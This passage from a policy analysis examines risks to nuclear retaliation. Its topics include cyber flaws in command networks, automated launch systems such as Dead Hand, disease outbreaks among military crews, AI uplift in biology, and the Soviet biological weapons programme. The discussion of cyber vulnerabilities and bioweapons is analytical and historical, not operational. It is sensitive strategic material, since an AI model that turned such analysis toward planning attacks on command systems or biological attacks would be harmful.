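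The three-day NSA outage matters most here. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after staff installed the PHP repairs. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered their return the next day because logging in put the heaviest load on the network.

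Much of the NSA's office routine was disrupted, but the agency said that its "mission-critical capabilities" remained fully operational. Sources quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) agreed that the agency had continued its intelligence work on the Middle East and its support for President Trump's trip to Asia, where he met the leaders of China and Russia. No public account suggests that the disruption affected nuclear command or other essential work.

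Still, a repair harmed a classified defence network in a way that an attacker might have wanted to. An organisation that learns of a serious flaw can install the fix at once and risk an outage, or test it first and stay exposed. Organisations face this choice more often because AI finds more flaws. One precaution is to update half of the command posts first so that a bad repair cannot disable them all at once, although the other half remains exposed until it is updated.

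An accidental outage has little counterforce value, because a rival can't predict it and would need a strike ready when it happened. The greater danger is that leaders could mistake it for an attack. American officials could investigate the NSA's network failure calmly because the president was holding talks with China and Russia that week. If the same network had failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, they would have had to consider sabotage first.

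### Old and isolated computers

Much of the equipment in nuclear command predates the internet. In 2016 the GAO found that a system for coordinating American nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force has since replaced. Hays writes that old or analogue designs are less exposed to some modern attacks. An attacker can't reach such a machine over the internet and can learn little about how it works from public software. An AI model trained on modern code would probably also have less relevant information to draw on.

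This protection is shrinking as the United States replaces old equipment. According to Hays, the risk is growing at the connections between old and new parts, where digital equipment can pass on malicious software or false data. Keeping everything old isn't safe either, because spare parts and the engineers who understand them run out. The new parts may also be faster and easier to repair.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Stuxnet as proof that cutting a system off from the internet does not always keep attackers out. Stuxnet, which the paper attributes to the United States and Israel, was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

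The NSA outage also showed that a network can be separate from the internet and still share its flaws. The agency's classified network used the same programming language as most of the world's websites, so it needed the same emergency repair. Finding such a flaw may no longer be hard for an attacker, although reaching it on a separate network still is.

### Why a secret flaw is an uncertain basis for a first strike

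Suppose an attacker has found a flaw in a rival's command system and a way to reach it. Testing the flaw could reveal it, and the rival may remove it by accident during an ordinary upgrade. If the chance of removal is 5 per cent a month, the flaw has a 29 per cent chance of still working after two years. If AI helps the rival search its own software and doubles the monthly chance of removal to 10 per cent, the two-year figure falls to 8 per cent. The attacker can use AI to look for replacements, but it has to know on the day of the strike that at least one flaw still works.

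The attacker also has to block every route that orders travel by. If there are four independent routes and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all four is only 66 per cent.

Failure is also worse than in an attack on the weapons themselves. A strike with a 0.9 probability of destroying each of 100 missiles leaves ten on average, and rarely many more. An attack on communications alone, in this example, leaves the victim able to fire either no missiles or all 100. The average is 34, and the attacker has a one-in-three chance of facing the whole arsenal.

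Even a completely successful attack may have only a temporary effect, because a submarine can wait for weeks while its government repairs a transmitter. If officers have authority to fire when they lose contact with the capital, cutting the connection could cause the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

A cyberattack is more useful in support of other weapons than on its own. A one-hour delay in the order to disperse could leave mobile launchers parked at their bases when missiles arrive. The attacker would need the flaw to work at a particular time, but only briefly. This is a more realistic danger than permanent paralysis of command.

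Leaders might gamble on a secret flaw despite these uncertainties. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which some teams had a way to exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many teams used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams that had it launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so the percentages are a poor guide to what governments would do. The readiness to use the exploit is more worrying, because an opponent may see what the player considers a limited step as the start of a disarming strike.

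### Acton's entanglement argument

James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy scholar, explained how such a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Many command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which Acton calls entanglement. Trinkunas and Lin cite satellites that warn of both conventional and nuclear missiles, and communications networks that carry orders to both kinds of forces.

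In a conventional war between the United States and China, American satellites would detect Chinese conventional missile launches and help American defences intercept the missiles. China would therefore have a sound military reason to disable the satellites. But the same satellites would warn Washington of a nuclear attack, so American leaders would lose part of that warning as well. Since a state would also disable these satellites before a nuclear strike, American leaders could not tell from the attack alone why China had done it.

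Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to escalation. The first is misinterpreted warning, in which the victim takes the attack as preparation for nuclear use, as in the example. The second is crisis instability, in which the victim fears losing its own nuclear forces and uses them early. The third is the damage-limitation window, which applies to a state that needs its sensors to destroy enemy missiles before launch or intercept them in flight. If it is losing those sensors, it may feel it has to act while it still can.

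Cyber operations make the problem worse because spying and sabotage can look alike at first. A government that discovers an intruder in its warning network may not know whether the intruder wants to read the data or shut the network down. Acton warned that the victim could mistake espionage for a destructive attack. AI could make such discoveries more common by helping spies get in and helping defenders notice them.

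Some evidence weighs against the more alarming versions of this argument. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine damaged its early-warning radars in 2024, and Trinkunas and Lin observe that the use of new technologies in that war has not so far led to nuclear escalation. But Acton's argument concerns wars between nuclear powers, and there have been very few of those to learn from.

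Giving nuclear forces their own satellites and networks would reduce the danger, but it would be expensive. A government may also prefer to keep nuclear and conventional communications on the same systems, hoping that fear of escalation will protect the conventional ones. Acton thought the most practical first step was for each government to make its own war planners take the risk into account, since this requires neither a treaty nor trust in the other side.

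### Automated retaliation

A government that fears losing its command system can arrange for retaliation to proceed without it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for this purpose, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working connection to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who could still decide not to fire.

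Dead Hand strengthened the Soviet second-strike capability by reducing what an attacker could gain from killing Soviet leaders or cutting them off. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based equivalent because faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Few specialists agree. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error. A fully automated system would have had no officer to make that judgement, and engineers have almost no real data on nuclear attacks for training a better system.

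Automation may also tempt governments because it makes threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would usually be irrational, so the target may expect its enemy to back down. A machine set to launch automatically would do so without a leader having to decide again. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain.

The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatened a nuclear strike if NATO ignored the warning. These versions differed in whether he kept control of the decision or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action. The first experiment had 800 members of the public. The second had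 about 1,060 and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the human-controlled and automated threats. The third had 117 members of Parliament.

Explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague warning in all three experiments. In the first, the share of participants who thought Russian nuclear use was likely if NATO defied the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The additional effect of automation was less consistent.

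| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

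Oddly, automation made members of Parliament less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The experiments also tested a threat made to help an invasion succeed, whereas Dead Hand was meant to answer a nuclear attack. They therefore provide little evidence about whether automation would deter a disarming strike. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this to an enemy without revealing how the system worked.

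In the first experiment, explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that automated its threats might soon face a better-armed rival.

Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Fear of a cyberattack is a poor reason to reconsider, because an automated system also depends on sensors and software that may have flaws. An intruder who blocks a president's orders may prevent retaliation, at least for a while, but one who feeds false data to a system that can launch by itself may start a war that no government chose.

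## The 2020 outbreak on the USS Theodore Roosevelt and the military value of biological weapons

As long as humans control nuclear weapons, a second strike depends on people who are well enough to carry it out. In 2020, COVID-19 took the American aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt out of service for almost ten weeks. Doctors examined everyone on board, so the outbreak is unusually good evidence of what a disease can do to a military crew, although nobody attacked the ship and American carriers no longer carry nuclear weapons.

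### How the carrier lost ten weeks

The USS Theodore Roosevelt visited Da Nang, in Vietnam, from 5 to 9 March 2020, after American health officials had called the visit low risk. According to a timeline by USNI News, a naval news service, the ship left with 39 sailors in quarantine because they had stayed in the same hotel as two infected travellers. All 39 tested negative on 14 March. Ten days later three other sailors tested positive, and none of them had been in close contact with the 39. The ship docked in Guam on 27 March.

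In *An outbreak of covid-19 on an aircraft carrier*, Kasper, Geibe and colleagues (2020) followed the whole crew for at least ten weeks. The table combines their figures with the dates from the Navy's inquiry.

| | USS Theodore Roosevelt |
|---|---|
| Crew | 4,779 |
| Confirmed infections | 1,271 (27 per cent of the crew) |
| Confirmed infections that never caused symptoms | 572 (45 per cent) |
| Sailors in hospital | 23, four of them in intensive care |
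| Deaths | 1 |
| Time in Guam | 27 March to 4 June, just under ten weeks |

More than 1,000 of the infections were identified within five weeks. About 77 per cent of the sailors who tested positive felt well at the time, so isolating only those who were ill could not stop the spread. Kasper and colleagues also found confirmed or suspected infections in about 42 per cent of the weapons department, compared with 5 per cent of the deck crew, who worked partly in the open air.

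The Navy lost much more working time to precautions than to illness. Symptoms affected 759 sailors. *Symptom Characterization and Outcomes of Sailors in Isolation After a COVID-19 Outbreak* reports a median symptom duration of seven days for a group of 736 infected sailors. If that was typical, sailors had symptoms for a combined total of about 5,300 days, less than 2 per cent of the crew's total time during the stay in Guam. Meanwhile, the Navy moved 4,079 sailors who had tested negative into single hotel rooms.

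In a war, the Navy might have kept the ship at sea and accepted more deaths. *U.S. Navy's Response to a Shipboard Coronavirus Outbreak* warns that the outbreak would quickly have exhausted the ship's medical capacity and that more sailors could have died without the hospital in Guam.

Mistakes probably made the outbreak worse. The inquiry, published in USNI News' *Complete Command Probe into USS Theodore Roosevelt COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020), found that the ship's leaders ordered few extra precautions after the first positive tests, then turned down makeshift quarters ashore because these did not fully meet health guidelines. It also found that they ended quarantine on the ship on 29 March, while more than 4,000 sailors were still aboard. The captain, Brett Crozier, emailed a plea for help that reached the press. The acting Navy secretary dismissed him and resigned a few days later.

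That spring, the virus infected 1,148 people on the French carrier Charles de Gaulle, fewer than on the Roosevelt but a much larger share of the crew, at 65 per cent. The French ship does have a nuclear role, because its aircraft can carry out nuclear strikes. France also has four missile submarines, so it did not depend on the carrier to retaliate.

### How nuclear crews avoided the virus

The American submarine force tried to keep the virus off its submarines. Each crew spent 14 days in quarantine aboard at the pier and took tests on the first day, after a week and at the end. The submarine left only if everyone tested negative. By July 2020 less than 0.5 per cent of the force's roughly 24,000 members, or fewer than about 120 people, had caught the virus, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Submarines, usually ideal for disease spread, have kept COVID-19 at bay* (2020). The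 force's commander said the pandemic had not delayed any deployment.

On land, the Air Force kept missile crews at their posts for at least 14 days instead of two or three (Reif, 2020, *Coronavirus Affects U.S. Nuclear Forces*). Each post then changed crews about twice a month rather than at least ten times, so there were fewer chances for someone to bring in the virus. Commanders also stopped tours of the most important areas and isolated some people before their shifts (Breaking Defense, 2020).

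By 22 April no member of a missile or bomber crew had tested positive, although nearly every American base with nuclear missiles, bombers or submarines had cases. These crews were easier to isolate than a carrier's crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the United States designed its nuclear forces to operate when cut off from the outside world.

Britain had less margin for error because it has only four missile submarines, and two were reportedly under repair in April 2020. *How nuclear forces worldwide are dealing with the coronavirus pandemic*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, quotes the British analyst Sebastian Brixey-Williams as saying that if a sailor brought the virus on patrol, the captain would have to return to port or risk the crew's lives.

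That October, more than 30 crew members of HMS Vigilant, one of Britain's four missile submarines, tested positive after a visit to an American base. Business Insider's *A COVID-19 outbreak struck a UK ballistic-missile sub* reports that sailors had broken isolation rules and left the base. Task & Purpose reported that the Royal Navy would not comment. The Royal Navy's *Warm welcome home for latest deterrent patrol* (2025) states that at least one British missile submarine has been at sea at all times since 1969. If so, the outbreak did not interrupt Britain's deterrent.

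China's missile force trained soldiers to do more than one job, so that a unit could operate with people missing. Illness also reached the top of Britain's nuclear chain of command in April 2020, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson went into intensive care and handed his duties to the foreign secretary. Brixey-Williams thought authority over nuclear weapons had very likely passed to a deputy as well.

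No public evidence shows that any country lost the ability to retaliate in 2020, but most of the assurances came from the forces themselves, which have good reason to appear ready. In March the commander responsible for American nuclear forces said the virus had not affected the mission, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The general in charge of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, later said his forces were more ready than ever. Nobody outside the services has published an audit of these claims.

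The effects on industry were clearer. Reif reports that most American plants making nuclear weapons parts cut back to essential work, and that the Pentagon expected major weapons programmes to slip by about three months. A longer pandemic might therefore have delayed new weapons even if crews could still operate the existing ones.

### Disease as a counterforce tool

The Roosevelt outbreak gives some reason for concern about nuclear crews, which are small, take a long time to train and share confined quarters. One infection could disable many of them at once, a common-cause failure that extra missiles would do little to prevent.

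The outbreak also suggests that disease is poorly suited to a disarming strike, which has to disable nearly all of its targets at about the same time. The Roosevelt reached Guam 18 days after it left Da Nang, and new cases continued for at least six weeks after that. The infection rates on the two carriers were 27 and 65 per cent, which suggests that the result of an attack would be hard to predict.

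An attacker would also have trouble knowing when a crew could no longer do its job and how long that would last, yet would need other weapons to arrive during that time. Most infected sailors on the Roosevelt felt well when they tested positive, and people who feel well can still carry out a launch order.

An outbreak ashore would also have limited effect on submarines. It might keep some of them in port, where a surprise nuclear attack could already destroy them, but it would not reach the crews at sea, whose retaliation an attacker has to fear. Because patrols last about two months, the outbreak would matter only if it lasted long enough to stop other crews from relieving those at sea.

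Quarantine before departure also makes it less likely that several crews will fall ill together, since each isolates separately and leaves on a different date. If each of five crews had an independent 5 per cent chance of having to abandon its patrol, the chance of all five doing so would be about one in three million. A country with a single submarine at sea, such as Britain, would face the full 5 per cent. Disease is therefore a greater worry for Britain than for the United States, although even then an attacker would have to know that the submarine had turned back.

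A contagious disease could also spread to the attacker's own troops, population and allies. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who specialise in the history of biological weapons, think COVID-19 gave governments another reason not to release such a disease deliberately. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), they argue that hardly anyone would benefit from doing so, except a hypothetical group that wanted to end the world.

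These points suggest that disease has very little counterforce value by itself. It could weaken conventional forces over weeks or months, as it did on the Roosevelt, and that could matter in a long war. But it would be a poor way to escape nuclear retaliation.

### Why states found little military use for biological weapons

States that tried to develop biological weapons seem to have reached a similar conclusion. By Cross and Carus's count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and no more than ten had offensive programmes at the same time. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale in war, against China in the Second World War, and the smaller attempts achieved little or nothing. Britain, France and the United States gave up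 their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons.

Many biological weapons programmes began without a clear military purpose. Cross and Carus describe scientific advisers who realised that such weapons were possible and persuaded governments to fund them, with only vague ideas about how armies would use them. The weapons also make a poor deterrent. A government has to reveal a deterrent for it to work, but it has to hide biological weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975.

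Other scholars think that states have held back from using biological weapons mainly because of a moral taboo. Cross and Carus put more weight on the weapons' lack of usefulness, and argue that governments readily ban weapons they do not want. If Cross and Carus are right, better technology could change states' minds, though they see no sign of this happening. Technology should matter less if the taboo was the main restraint.

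Cross and Carus acknowledge that their evidence is limited because governments keep these programmes extremely secret. American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The low count of known programmes is therefore only somewhat reassuring, since it could omit a large one. The Soviet case also shows that at least one superpower thought the weapons were worth a great deal of money. Cross and Carus accept that states may still want biological weapons for assassination, sabotage or attacks on an economy, though none of these uses would do much to reduce nuclear retaliation.

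Those who expect AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts or organisms) to change this argue that history shows only what older science could do. *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a National Defense University study for the Pentagon based on research, interviews and two workshops in 2025, describes "a rapidly expanding array of biothreats" to the United States and its allies. It cites a 2024 warning from American intelligence that advances in dual-use technology could make new kinds of biological threat possible.

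Cross and Carus call this kind of reasoning technological determinism, because it assumes that governments will build whatever technology allows. They point out that biology has advanced enormously while the number of known state programmes has stayed low. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the National Defense University's study is about what an enemy could do and how to deter it, whereas Cross and Carus ask what states have wanted to do. A defence planner has reason to prepare for a capability before anyone wants it, but that preparation is not evidence that rivals have begun to want it.

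To make biological weapons useful for counterforce, the new technology would have to do more than make a disease more dangerous. A more dangerous disease would still take time to spread, could still harm the attacker, and would not affect a crew that had left port before the outbreak began.

### What tests of AI in biology have found

AI models have become very good at answering technical questions about biology. War on the Rocks describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. In June 2025 OpenAI said that its next models would reach "high" capability in biology, its label for a level that requires extra safeguards.

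A March 2025 report from the US National Academies concluded that software for designing biological molecules could not yet create from scratch a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

Answering questions is also different from doing laboratory work. Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025 that no public test had checked whether AI advice on biological weapons worked in practice. They quote a researcher at Cambridge University who called the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point".

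A trial that the research group Active Site published in early 2026 measured part of this difference. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the main series, compared with 7 per cent of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger, so the result may no longer hold.

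Developers have added safeguards as their models have improved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including software that blocks dangerous answers about biological weapons. The company said it had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule this out. Such filters work only on services that the company controls, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Cross and Carus also cite researchers who think people have exaggerated how much protection AI companies' security measures provide.

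Much of the public debate is about terrorists and others without expert training. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, for example, argues that AI will make the barriers to bioterrorism fall faster. Bioterrorism could endanger many civilians without threatening a nuclear force. A state that wanted to weaken a rival's nuclear forces would already have trained scientists, so a model that helps beginners would add little. AI might help those scientists work faster, but published tests provide much less evidence about that. It would not help them get a disease to crews who are already isolated.

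### Uncertain attribution and protection as a deterrent

A threat of punishment deters an attack only if the attacker expects to be identified. Satellites can usually show where a missile came from, but an outbreak is harder to trace. It may be natural, deliberate or the result of a laboratory accident, and the first cases may appear long after the event that caused them.

The Navy could not be certain how the virus reached the Roosevelt, even though it could question the crew and examine the ship's records. Seapower's *81-Page Report on Response to Outbreak Aboard Carrier Spreads Blame* says investigators ruled out supply flights and concluded that the visit to Da Nang was the likely source. Investigating a suspected attack would be harder because it would require evidence from inside a hostile country.

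If one in 100 suspicious outbreaks is deliberate, and investigators find evidence that is ten times as likely after an attack as after a natural outbreak, the chance that this outbreak was an attack rises from 1 per cent to only about 9 per cent. The government would still not know which country to blame.

To deter an attacker who expects a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be ten times as severe as one that was certain. A government can threaten a harsher penalty, but its enemies may doubt that it would order a devastating reprisal on weak evidence. Cross and Carus regard deniability as one of the few real advantages of biological weapons.

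Uncertainty could also lead a government to punish the wrong country. If many missile crews fell ill during a crisis, their country's leaders might suspect an attack and fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia's years of false claims that the United States and others run secret biological weapons programmes would add to this risk, because its officials would already have an explanation for any outbreak among their own forces.

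The other way to deter an attack is to convince the attacker that it would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. It does not require the victim to identify the attacker, and the measures that would make an attack fail also protect crews from natural disease. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes such a strategy for the United States.

Early detection gives commanders time to separate healthy crews from infected ones. The Roosevelt had specialists with testing equipment on board from 11 March, nearly two weeks before the first positive result, but they had limited capacity to test for the virus. Testing only people who felt ill would have missed most of the infections. Testing everyone repeatedly works better. If each test detects 70 per cent of infections and the tests' errors are independent, three tests together miss fewer than 3 per cent.

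Vaccines limit outbreaks but do not always prevent them. *Genomic and virologic characterization of samples from a shipboard outbreak of COVID-19* notes that later outbreaks on ships with mostly vaccinated crews spread less and ended sooner. But Servies, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Outbreak of COVID-19 Among a Highly Vaccinated Population*, describe an outbreak in July 2021 on a US Navy ship where more than 98 per cent of the roughly 350 people aboard had been vaccinated. Vaccines also take time to develop, and there was none for COVID-19 when the Roosevelt's crew fell ill.

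Isolating crews is the most dependable of these protections against an unfamiliar disease because it worked before a vaccine existed. However, fourteen days of quarantine before a two-month patrol adds almost a quarter to the time a crew spends confined. Isolation also depends on discipline, as the Vigilant outbreak showed. The United States assigns two crews to each missile submarine, so a healthy crew could replace a sick one if commanders kept the two apart.

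The National Defense University's study concludes that the United States has no comprehensive strategy for deterring biological attack, and that the Pentagon cannot deter one without help from the rest of the government. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) reports that more than 100 senior officials and other leaders attended the study's launch in March 2026.

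In Jervis's terms, quarantine and testing are clearly defensive, and a rival loses nothing from them unless it was planning an attack. Vaccine research is harder for outsiders to judge, because scientists may have to study dangerous organisms to protect people from them.

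## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the risk of a new biological arms race

The Soviet Union took advantage of this difficulty for two decades. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons while expanding a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Much of the work went on in institutes that appeared to do medical or agricultural research. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so the case shows that a country may expand its programme when it cannot verify that a rival has disarmed.

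### A treaty and a secret expansion

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States then had a stockpile of nearly 80 tons, according to *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020). Negotiators had always discussed biological and chemical weapons together until Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971.

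The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The British draft of the convention banned research on these weapons and provided for inspections. The historian Milton Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators worked out the final text together, and that it contained neither provision.

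At the end of 1971, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme, which eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. They belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries and to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but reported to the military. Its scientists were to apply genetic engineering, which researchers in the West were just developing.

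The programme dated from 1928. Leitenberg points out that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy then, and says that no other country had such a programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had in the country's three previous wars. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that, according to one of its former scientists, military commanders considered ending it. Historians have therefore tried to explain why the Soviet leadership rescued it just as the Americans were giving up theirs.

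### Why Moscow expanded the programme

The Soviet documents on this decision are still secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history together, interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists, but none had the clearance to know what the leadership had discussed.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The work had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all remembered the KGB, the Soviet security service, telling them in briefings that the American programme was continuing.

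Many Soviet officers and scientists may have believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence agencies must have known that the Americans had stopped, because they saw the raw reports. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. Leitenberg adds that Soviet spies apparently never found a possible site for a secret American programme. There is no proof that the people who made the decision believed such a programme existed.

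American deception may have added to the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

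These messages reached Moscow in the two years before the expansion, so the timing fits. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that they also think false beliefs about American work led the Soviet Union to produce more of at least one weapon. The Central Committee papers that historians obtained in 2006 never mention the deception, but the earliest dates from 1986, so the omission proves little. The deception probably strengthened an existing suspicion, but it can't explain a programme that was already more than 40 years old.

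The best-supported explanation for the programme is that ambitious scientists and officers wanted the funding it would bring. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had, until 1964, backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the country's top political body, the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

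Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since 1954. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and genetic engineering gave him a new argument against that view. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the defence ministry. In 1974 the government issued a second decree to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, so civilian science also benefited.

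Nearly all the former scientists named Ovchinnikov as the most influential figure, but the evidence is second-hand. The remark about medicines may be apocryphal, and the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee had only heard about it from friends.

The explanations also depend on one another. Ovchinnikov probably won support by warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons, so he needed his listeners to fear the United States. But that fear had not stopped the programme from stagnating in the 1960s, before he and Smirnov began to promote it.

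China may have been another motive, because Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Pilch and Pomper cite insiders who thought the programme was aimed mainly at China. A presentation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011) still listed the programme's intended target and military doctrine as unknown.

### What Western intelligence missed

American intelligence on the programme was poor throughout the 1970s, and the first strong clue came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, their findings included roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit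 by the Soviet defence minister.

American agencies disagreed about what this meant. According to the US State Department's declassified *Intelligence Assessment* from the period, most members of an intelligence committee thought it highly probable that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that weapons stocks had been involved in the accident but saw too little evidence of current production.

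It took 15 years to establish the cause of the outbreak publicly, even though the date and place were known and dozens of people had died. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the plant, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

The United States knew that the programme existed. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 report in which the US government accused the Soviet Union of maintaining one. But American intelligence did not know how large the programme was until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. During the Second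 World War, the Allies made the opposite mistake with Germany, overestimating its biological weapons, while knowing almost nothing about the extent of Japan's.

### How well the security dilemma explains the case

The Soviet reaction to Nixon's decision fits Jervis's expectation that states will have trouble reassuring one another when offensive and defensive preparations look alike. The United States destroyed its weapons in front of foreign journalists and let Soviet officials into the buildings, but it could not prove that the work had not moved elsewhere. Soviet officials could always claim that universities and private companies had taken it over, and Russian officials still make the same claim.

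The theory also expects a threatened state to respond in kind, but this case fits that prediction less well. The United States accused Moscow of cheating in 1984 and learned the scale of the programme a few years later, yet it continued to rely on nuclear weapons and did not restart its own biological weapons programme. The Soviet build-up was therefore one-sided, and a one-sided build-up is hard to stop from outside because the other state has no similar weapons to give up in return.

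The Second World War comes closer to the pattern Jervis described. Cross and Carus accept that the Allies organised their programmes to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons, a threat they overestimated. But they argue that in the United States, scientific advisers already wanted a programme, and officials used weak intelligence about Germany to justify it.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

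The convention lets states keep dangerous organisms for medical and protective purposes, so the same laboratory work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control because weapons work is hard to tell from civilian work and the same technology is used throughout the economy. Inspectors would need intrusive and expensive access, and might still miss a violation.

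Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories and factories that could do weapons work, and five of them do. If inspectors visit 50 at random, they have about a 23 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. If they recognise weapons work only half the time, their chance of catching the country falls to about 12 per cent. If they also wrongly suspect one innocent site in 50, they will raise one false alarm on average. Inspectors do much better when they can use a defector's information or a satellite image to choose which sites to visit.

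Negotiators later spent years on an agreement that would have added inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

A government can also destroy its weapons but keep the ability to make more. In 1986 Soviet leaders began to discuss a plan to destroy their stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme, after which inspectors might have found no weapons.

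### What access in the 1990s settled

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments asked Moscow to close the programme in March 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as 15 further appeals by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. The National Security Archive has published a May 1990 memo to him on the subject. Leitenberg notes that Gorbachev's political position was weak at the time and that his own military often lied to him.

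Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia promised to give Britain and the United States access to its military biological facilities, but talks on how to arrange this had failed by 1996. The three main military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

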